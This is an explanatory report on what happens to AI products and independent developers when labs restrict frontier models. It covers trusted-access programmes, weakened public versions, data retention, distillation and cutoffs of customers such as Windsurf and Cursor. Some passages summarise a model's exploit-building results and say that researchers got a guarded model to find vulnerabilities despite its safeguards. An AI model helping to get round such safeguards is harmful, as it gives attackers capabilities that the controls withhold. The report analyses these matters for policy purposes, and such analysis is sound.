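# What happens to AI products and independent developers when leading labs restrict frontier models

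## How AI products depend on frontier models, and how access is restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and very few companies can afford to train one. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three labs: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT series) and Google (Gemini). Most other companies that sell AI products pay to use a model from one of these labs or a smaller rival. Their software sends text to the lab's computers and gets text back through an interface called an API, and the lab usually charges by the amount of text processed. These products, their developers and their users therefore all depend on a model that another company controls.

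*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the AI supply chain by role. Infrastructure firms provide chips, data centres and cloud computing. Data providers supply training material, model providers train the models, and intermediaries sell services such as monitoring. User-facing firms offer the resulting products to users, who may be individual consumers or large companies. One firm can hold several roles. Google, for example, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and sells apps built on it, so a developer who pays to use Gemini may be buying from a competitor.

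### One request, from user to lab and back

Suppose a lawyer uses a contract-review app made by a company of five people. The lawyer uploads a contract and asks which clauses are risky. The company's software adds its own instructions and perhaps some reference documents, then sends the request to the lab's servers with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. The lab can screen the request before the model answers. The company's software then formats the answer and shows it to the lawyer.

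The lawyer pays the company, often a flat monthly fee, and the company pays the lab for tokens, the word fragments labs use to measure text. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic sells to the general public, costs $8 per million tokens sent in and $40 per million sent back, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those rates, sending a 20,000-token contract and getting a 1,000-token answer costs the company 20 cents. A lawyer who does this 500 times in a month costs the company $100, regardless of the subscription fee.

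Companies also commonly buy the model from a cloud reseller instead of the lab. Amazon sold Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, through its Bedrock service, and InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI was bringing its GPT-6 Astra model to Bedrock and to Microsoft's Azure. The company then contracts with and pays the cloud firm, which can resell only what the lab allows. In another common arrangement, users supply their own API key and pay the lab directly, and the app only provides the software for using the model.

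Several parties can stop the lawyer's request. The app company can stop using the model or cut off the lawyer, and a reseller can close the company's account. The lab can refuse one request, slow or close one account, or withdraw the model from everyone. A government can also order the lab to restrict access. Anthropic pulled two models under a US export order in June 2026, which *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes as part of the models' "checkered history". The lawyer has no contract with the lab and may not know which lab supplies the model.

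### Why products become tied to one model

The company's instructions, tests and error handling are tailored to one model's behaviour. It could send the same request to another lab, but Hopkins and colleagues observe that such applications can be costly to "transplant". Staying with the same lab also takes work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it changed how its API preserves the model's reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation, and it referred developers to a migration guide in its changelog, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

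*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period mathematical model of this dependence. In the first period, a lab sets a licence fee and decides how much technical information and tooling to publish. A deployer, the firm that builds the application, pays the fee and invests in adapting the lab's model. In the second period, a rival lab enters. By then the deployer has learned where the first model is strong and how it fails, which makes further work with the same model family cheaper. This experience ties the deployer to the first lab to the extent that it doesn't carry over to the rival's model.

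The lab's best strategy then depends on how strong the learning is:

- With weak learning, the lab charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the deployer leave when the rival arrives.
- With stronger learning, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt.
- With very strong learning, it cuts the fee. Heavy early use builds the experience that later holds the deployer in place.

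So a lab can use a low price to make a builder dependent. This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real firms switch. The lab in the theory always sells, and it can change only its fee and the information it publishes. The theory therefore leaves out the restrictions at issue here, which are refusing a customer or selling that customer a worse model than others get.

### Who keeps access and who loses it

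A hobbyist here is a person who uses a model personally and at low volume, without the right to resell it, mostly through a first-party application (one that the lab builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT). A monitored enterprise user is an identified firm whose contract lets the lab log, retain and review its requests. An independent developer is a person or firm that builds products on models it does not own and is not controlled by a model maker. Examples include the contract-review company and Notion, which Xu and colleagues cite for building a feature on Anthropic's API. Cursor, a popular coding tool, was an independent developer until 14 August 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its purchase of the firm.

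This report considers restrictions under which hobbyists can still use the labs' apps and vetted firms can still use the models, with their use logged. The open API, which anyone can use to build a product by accepting standard terms and paying, closes or gets worse. If it stays open, developers might get a weaker model than the one in the lab's own app, get the same model months later, or face a price at which their product no longer makes money.

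The title question can also be about tighter limits on hobbyists and monitored firms themselves, such as smaller app quotas or stricter contract terms. This report covers both readings, which overlap because many developers start as hobbyists and some of their customers are firms that could pass a lab's checks.

### The forms a restriction takes

"Restricting a model" can mean at least nine different things.

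- No release. The lab keeps a model for its own staff. Frontier models generally pass through this stage, and a lab can leave one there. Before Fable 5.2 went on sale, Anthropic's engineers had already used it to complete software migrations that the company calls "otherwise-infeasible".

- Release to vetted users only. Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks for cyberdefence or life-science work, under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Schemes of this kind are known as trusted-access programmes; Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are the best-known examples.

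- Delayed release. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a select group of cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026. Subscribers to its most expensive plan, paying developers and businesses got the model on 10 November, about two weeks later, as Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reported.

- A weakened public version. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit work in cybersecurity and biology.

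- Bans on certain uses. The customer may buy the model but not use it for everything. OpenAI's terms rule out distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had broken OpenAI's terms, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

- Compulsory logging. Customers for Anthropic's Mythos models must by default let the company keep their traffic for 30 days.

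- Quotas and price. Anthropic's free plan includes no Fable models. Subscribers to its Pro plan pay for them by use, on top of the subscription, while those on the dearer Max plan can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on them, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets out. Developers meet the same thing as a tariff. Google launched Carbon's API at $2 per million tokens in and $10 out, and announced that both rates would double on 1 December.

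- Exclusion by country or nationality. After the export order of June 2026, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. A milder case is the use of Carbon inside Google Search, which Google offers only in supported countries.

- Termination of one customer. OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, saying that the record of Musk's companies left it unable to be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Existing models stayed available during the notice period. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) points out that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their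 own API keys, at standard prices. In November OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, so the cutoff never took effect.

Weakened versions are harder to judge because they affect some users much more than others. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a gap most builders would never notice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it routed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). That average is a poor guide for a company that tests software for security holes, because the safeguards target its ordinary work. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are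 now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that some legitimate security work might also be rerouted. OpenAI gave a similar warning in November, when it paired lower API prices for Astra with stricter cyber safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

These forms of restriction also overlap. A developer who builds on Fable 5.2 today gets a weakened version at a set price, and may have customers whose own plans limit their use of the same model.

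### What anyone can buy in December 2026

Anyone who can pay, in a country that the labs serve, can still build on a general version of each lab's leading models through an API. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through its API and on all its paid plans. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra through its API, also at $8 and $40 per million tokens, and offers it in preview in ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex (Digital Matters, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Google has opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), though consumers need a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States. Only selected users get Mythos 5.2. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, the first Astra model, OpenAI explained that it would likewise reserve the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a group of testers, with wider defensive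 access to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The labs also have stronger models that they have not released to anybody. The restrictions studied in this report therefore exist for cybersecurity and parts of biology, but remain a prospect for general-purpose models. Danger alone has not led the labs to close their APIs so far. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own risk scale, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release along with that rating.

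There are three competing views about what would happen if labs restricted access further. The first is that restriction is justified, because only people a lab can identify should have access to the most dangerous abilities, and that ordinary developers would lose little. The second is that labs will use their control of access against firms that compete with their own products. The third is that rival labs and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will soon supply whatever a restricting lab withholds.

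## The view that restriction is justified and its costs are small

One argument for restriction is computer security. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it, so supporters of restriction want the repairers to have it first. They also want to stop rival labs from copying a model through its outputs, and to keep records that reveal misuse spread over many requests.

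### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind that decision. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. The researchers asked it to turn those flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

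A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The whole search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

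Anthropic had not trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which ordinary software developers pay for. So a lab can't sell those improvements without the hacking skill that comes with them. It has to put a reliable filter in front of the model or withhold the whole model. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no lab, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

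Outside tests support this view. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended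 ones.

Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the end. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers also caused alarm at first, and defenders now depend on them. The danger is in the period before defenders gain the advantage. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that publishing a patch even helps attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was.

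The Glasswing partners used their head start to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Fixes to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, came much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a wider count of 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws. These figures are early, since the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, but they suggest that early access protects the public only as fast as people can fix the flaws the model finds.

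The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check. Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports him on finding vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify despite its safeguards. The Amazon researchers' report had led to the US export order of June. The gap between models is much clearer when they have to build exploits and link them into a full attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names that ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. The misuse argument is therefore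 strongest for a narrow set of abilities, and it gives a lab little reason to keep a model from developers once a filter can block those abilities.

### Distillation and the value of outputs

Distillation turns an API into a source of training data. A developer sends a strong model many tasks, such as fixing bugs in code, and stores the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model to predict those answers token by token, and the weaker model picks up some of the strong model's skill. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes other uses for the strong model, such as writing new practice problems, cleaning up existing training data, and grading the weaker model's attempts. The developer can do all of this without the strong model's weights, the trained parameters that labs guard most closely.

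In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation attacks on Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

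In September Anthropic accused seven China-based labs of distilling Claude, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, rejected the charge. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations aim to hold China back.

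Anthropic gives two reasons why people outside the company should care about model copying. A copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and copying helps Chinese labs make up for the advanced chips that US export controls deny them. CNAS acknowledges that the labs also have a commercial motive, since they lose more by helping a competitor than they earn from its API fees.

Analysts disagree about how much the copying helps. CNAS infers that it helps a good deal, partly because the three campaigns yielded an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the set of example answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 model held about 6.4 billion. CNAS also thinks capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to have made such an effort without benefiting from it. It concedes that nobody outside those firms can measure the gain directly. That would take two training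 runs, identical except for the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The token estimate comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who draws a more modest conclusion from it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough data to improve a model meaningfully, but Lambert did not consider it crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities, and thought DeepSeek's share was negligible. One reason is that the best models now get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and learns from the scores. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Lambert later added in *How distillation is used today* that copied answers mainly help a lab get started in a new field, and that the strongest model is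 often not the best teacher. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) also doubts that the Chinese labs would slow down much without access to US models.

DeepSeek is a difficult case for CNAS's argument because it made by far the fewest exchanges of the three and still builds some of China's most powerful models. But Lambert used the February figures, and the Alibaba operation alone was about nine times as large as those three campaigns combined. US agencies have since accused six Chinese firms of distillation, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's AI sector. Distillation on a huge scale is well evidenced, but there is much less support for the claim that stopping it would hold rivals back for long.

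Distillation matters to independent developers because they use the same API as the distillers. Lambert wrote in February that if distillation were an extreme risk, labs would keep their best models for their own products. Lambert did not expect any leading lab to give up its API soon, and so far none has.

The law gives labs little help with the outputs themselves. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, goes through the options under US law:

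- Copyright protects work with a human author, and a model is not one. The lab's own code may qualify, but distillation doesn't copy it.
- Patents cover an implementation or a method, and distillation by itself copies neither.
- Trade secrets have to be secret, and anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs.
- Breach of the lab's terms of service is common in distillation, but it does not generally count as a crime under the US anti-hacking statute, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in 2021.

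Sokhansanj sees a stronger legal case against people who use false identities to regain access after a lab has cut them off. If that is right, identity checks have legal as well as practical value, because they create the barrier that a fraudster has to get past. Sokhansanj would use the law against such fraud and leave distillation itself alone. Lambert takes a similar view in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, and warns that a broad crackdown would mostly hurt Western academics and small companies. Many of them train small, specialised models partly on the outputs of larger ones, for example to turn PDF files into clean text.

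### Why labs want logs and known customers

A distiller's individual requests often don't look suspicious. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. This is ordinary work when it comes from one customer, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is building a training set. Cyberattacks can also be split into many harmless-looking tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks each request in isolation will miss both kinds of misuse.

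This is why Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and applied it even to traffic through cloud resellers. It promised not to train on the data and to record every time a person looked at it. Knowing the customer's identity helps to connect the requests, but it isn't sufficient. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Those accounts would have passed any identity check, and only a change in their behaviour could reveal the theft.

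Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept these terms, because privacy rules limit what a supplier may store. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI began testing a system in August that looks for misuse across related requests without retaining the customer's data.

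Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic gave way and agreed to let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under a new system. The system automatically scans a rolling window of traffic and sends any alerts to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until it was ready. There is still a case for linking requests over time, but the lab doesn't have to store them. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 organisations, including the largest US banks. The system depends on customers having staff to read the alerts, and a company of five may have nobody to do that.

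### What the restrictions cost everyone else

Supporters of restriction argue that ordinary customers lose little, and Fable 5 is their best example. It went on sale on 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, at less than half that model's price. Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, can trigger a switch from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The great majority of sessions involve no switch, and in those Anthropic considers Fable 5 effectively equal to Mythos 5.

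The filter also worked in Anthropic's tests. On an evaluation based on Firefox vulnerabilities, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Fable 5 scored zero, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Nobody tried to get around the safeguards in those tests, so they do not show what a determined attacker could achieve. In its commentary *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI considered it reasonable to offer a restricted model and a guarded public one while security teams continue their work.

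According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that requests to Fable 5 for routine incident response and basic forensic work were redirected to Opus 4.8. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry were also redirected, whether or not they were dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

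At launch, Anthropic expected harmless requests to trigger the switch less often as testing continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three weeks later, however, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It had trained the classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report and get the June export order lifted. Part of the burden now falls on ordinary software developers, who had seemed to be safe from it.

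The claim that delays are short also fits general abilities better than cyber abilities. The wait for general abilities was about two months. Since April, only vetted organisations have had access to the strongest cyber abilities, and developers of security products have no date for a wider release.

### Who decides whom to trust

Tanya Verma objects in *The Closing of the Frontier* that a private firm alone decides who is trusted, and that its vetted partners can also be breached. If she is right, restriction concentrates power in the lab without reliably keeping the model away from attackers.

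Supporters of restriction have a fair answer to concerns about breaches. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, each had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A thief who steals a partner's login also gets less than one who steals the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) stresses that a lab can monitor, limit and cut off use of a model it hosts, but not of a copy someone has downloaded. But the lab can cut off a thief only after someone notices the theft, and every new partner is another place to break in. Detection can be harder when the customer holds the logs, because an alert to the customer works well against an outsider with a stolen password but badly if the customer is careless or is itself the culprit.

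Defenders of restriction mostly concede the objection about private power. Anthropic says it chooses new partners in consultation with the US government, and it has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier labs. Toh and Jain would go further by having public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the conditions of access. They propose open access to systems of limited capability, registration for stronger ones, and recorded access for vetted organisations at the frontier. This would address Verma's complaint that a company is the sole judge, but it is still a proposal.

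Public control would also carry risk for developers. The June export order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

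## The view that labs will use access against their competitors

Anthropic sells its models to companies that make coding tools, and it also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI has Codex, and Google has Gemini Code Assist. Each lab therefore has a reason unrelated to security to turn away some customers.

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) worry that a lab can use its control of the model against the startups it competes with, though they don't mind labs making applications. Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Tom Wheeler is a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. They want labs to give access without discrimination, as policymakers once required of railroads, telegraphs and telephones.

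Cutting off access is the most visible way for a lab to hurt a competitor, but it can also slow the competitor's requests, cap their number, hold back the newest version or charge more. The competitor may not be able to tell this from ordinary congestion. In *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt paper, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) cite a case one step up the supply chain, where the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce AI chips so it could serve its partner, a big lab. They also worry about labs' investments. OpenAI's startup fund owns part of Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so OpenAI would gain by treating Harvey better than other legal startups, though they don't claim that it has done so.

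Labs' motive to use access against their competitors may be getting stronger. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes the leading models as increasingly alike, which makes it hard to earn much from selling access to them. The labs have spent enormous sums on computing and are looking to applications for profit. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software to those professions, fell sharply.

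Anthropic's contract terms would also let it act on such a motive. Its commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings points out that this could cover any coding, legal or financial app. The Google and OpenAI terms it quotes are narrower and forbid only the development of competing models. Anthropic evidently doesn't enforce its clause against every coding tool, since it supplies Claude to several, but a company on the standard terms can't rule out enforcement.

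### Windsurf loses Claude

The standard example is Windsurf, a coding tool whose default model came from Anthropic. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. On 5 May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was withdrawing nearly all the capacity it supplied for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of 3.7 that reasons at length before answering. Ramzanali and Rajan report five days' notice. Windsurf described the notice as less than a week in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which carries the name of Cognition, the company that later bought Windsurf. Windsurf wrote that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had wanted to keep Claude as its recommended model.

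Anthropic first said it made the decision to save capacity for "sustainable partnerships". On 5 June Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, said more directly at a TechCrunch conference that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic was trying to relieve with new infrastructure from Amazon.

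Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other suppliers, but couldn't find enough in time to meet demand. It removed the affected models for users on free and trial plans unless they supplied their own Anthropic API key. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was also available only with a user's own key. Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw users to that model. Press reports described frustrated users, some of whom left for competing tools.

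OpenAI's purchase then fell through. In July Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff. Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Two days after reports of Cognition's purchase, Windsurf announced that all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

Kaplan said Anthropic didn't want to supply OpenAI, and the timing fits that explanation better than the second motive Ramzanali and Rajan stress, which is that Windsurf competed with Claude Code. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code in July, when its paying users got Claude back. Even so, Windsurf lost its main model over an OpenAI takeover that never happened.

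Anthropic's other known cutoffs also involved rival labs. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude through Cursor. OpenAI's notice to Cursor, which Constantin reports it reversed in December, also followed a purchase by the owner of a rival lab. Each of these cases involved a rival lab or an app maker tied to one. The cases are good evidence that labs refuse to supply rival labs, but weaker evidence that labs will refuse any company whose app competes with theirs.

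### When a cutoff pays

Economists call it foreclosure when a company harms a rival by denying it an input it needs or by supplying that input on worse terms. Whether this is profitable for a lab depends mainly on how many of the rival's users switch to the lab's own product.

Suppose a lab makes a monthly profit of $4 on each person who uses its model through a rival's app, and $12 on each person who uses the lab's own app. If the rival has 100 users, the lab makes $400 a month from them. If the lab cuts the rival off and 40 of those users move to its own app, it makes $480, which is $80 more than before. If only 30 move, it makes $360, which is $40 less. The break-even share is the profit per user on the rival's app divided by the profit per user on the lab's own app, here 4/12, so the cutoff raises the lab's profit if more than a third of the users move.

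A lab can profit from raising its price even when it would lose money by cutting a rival off. Suppose the lab raises its fee so that it earns $5 per user instead of $4, the rival passes the increase on to its 100 users, and 30 of them leave. A lab with no app of its own would then earn $350 instead of $400. But if the lab has an app and 30% of those who left, nine people, move to it, they bring in another $108, for a total of $458. A cutoff would lose money at the same 30% rate. A price increase is also much harder for outsiders to recognise as an attack, since suppliers raise prices for many reasons.

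These sums leave out two things that discourage foreclosure. The first is that the rival may find another supplier. If it switches to another lab's model and keeps 80 of its 100 users, the lab that cut it off gives up $400 and can win at most 20 users, worth $240. Other labs have an incentive to supply the rival. Hours after OpenAI's notice to Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext.

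A cutoff may also drive away some of the lab's remaining customers. Suppose the lab earns $4,000 a month from other app makers. If the cutoff frightens them into moving 2% of that business elsewhere, the lab loses $80, which is its whole gain in the 40% case. After Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, developers worried publicly that it might do the same to them.

Other omitted factors make foreclosure more attractive. A lab that is well ahead of its rivals for a few months after a major release can expect more users to follow the model, because the app can't replace it with an equally good one. A lab that is short of computing power can sell the freed capacity to someone else, so it doesn't really lose the $400. And cutting off a rival lab may be worth the cost even if no users move, if it keeps that lab from studying the model or earning money from it.

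### What happened when Apple and Google competed with their developers

Apple and Google run app stores and also release apps that compete with the ones they host. Economists have measured how outside developers respond to this competition and to the fear of it. The developers in these studies kept their access to the platform, so the results are less informative about what happens when a platform's owner cuts developers off.

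Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, looked for moments when Android developers had reason to expect that Google would soon compete with them. Apple had launched an app or important feature that competed with outside developers 31 times, and Google entered the same field in 84% of those cases, usually after Apple. An Apple launch was therefore a warning to Android developers. Wen and Zhu studied three of these launches, covering flashlights, podcasts and a feature called Guided Access, and compared the threatened developers' apps with unaffected developers' apps in the same category.

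The threatened developers cut innovation on the affected apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%. They stayed on Android, updating their other apps 4% more often and introducing between 3% and 10% more new ones. Developers of popular apps instead increased innovation on the threatened app by 7.8%. An earlier draft, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (Wen and Zhu, 2016), also reports that developers reduced their work on the affected apps further after Google actually entered. Wen and Zhu don't conclude that users were worse off, since users may not have needed so many similar flashlight apps.

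By contrast, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) examined 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and found a 9.6% increase in major updates. Google's entry seems to have drawn users' attention to photography apps in general.

*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a market in its own App Store, using similar apps on Google's store as the comparison. After Apple's entry, about 22% fewer new competitors appeared, but existing apps didn't leave at a higher rate. Many switched from free to paid. The effect on prices was about 12 times as large when Apple built the feature into the iPhone's operating system as when it released a separate app. Demand grew for apps that remained different from Apple's product, but not for its closest competitors.

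If AI follows this pattern, the main harm from a lab's move into applications will be that some companies are never founded. But the effects behind Leyden's averages varied widely, and many of the 22 markets showed no detectable effect. Leyden concludes that regulators should look at particular cases rather than restrict every platform owner in the same way, which counts against a single rule for all labs.

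### What a neutrality rule would require

Ramzanali and Rajan propose such a rule and supply a sample bill. Its central clause, adapted from the US Communications Act of 1934, would forbid a lab to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated customers". The clause covers prices, discounts, access, speed, rate limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can get. The lab's own applications count as customers, as do its partners, companies it has invested in and companies that have invested in it. A lab could still charge more for faster or better service, provided that comparable customers could buy it on comparable terms.

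The bill then prohibits five specific practices:

- bundling a model with a product that the model doesn't need
- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power or another resource is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- using an app's nonpublic business information to compete with that app
- making access to the lab's products depend on any of these practices.

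Labs would also have to publish their prices, their grounds for refusing service and their rules for deciding whose requests come first.

The exceptions are for security and law enforcement. A lab wouldn't have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that are on US sanctions, export-control or national security lists, and it wouldn't have to break any other law. The last exception, on malicious and fraudulent use, needs redrafting. Its literal wording frees a lab from any duty to protect against such use, but the paper's discussion makes clear that the exception is meant to let the lab refuse it.

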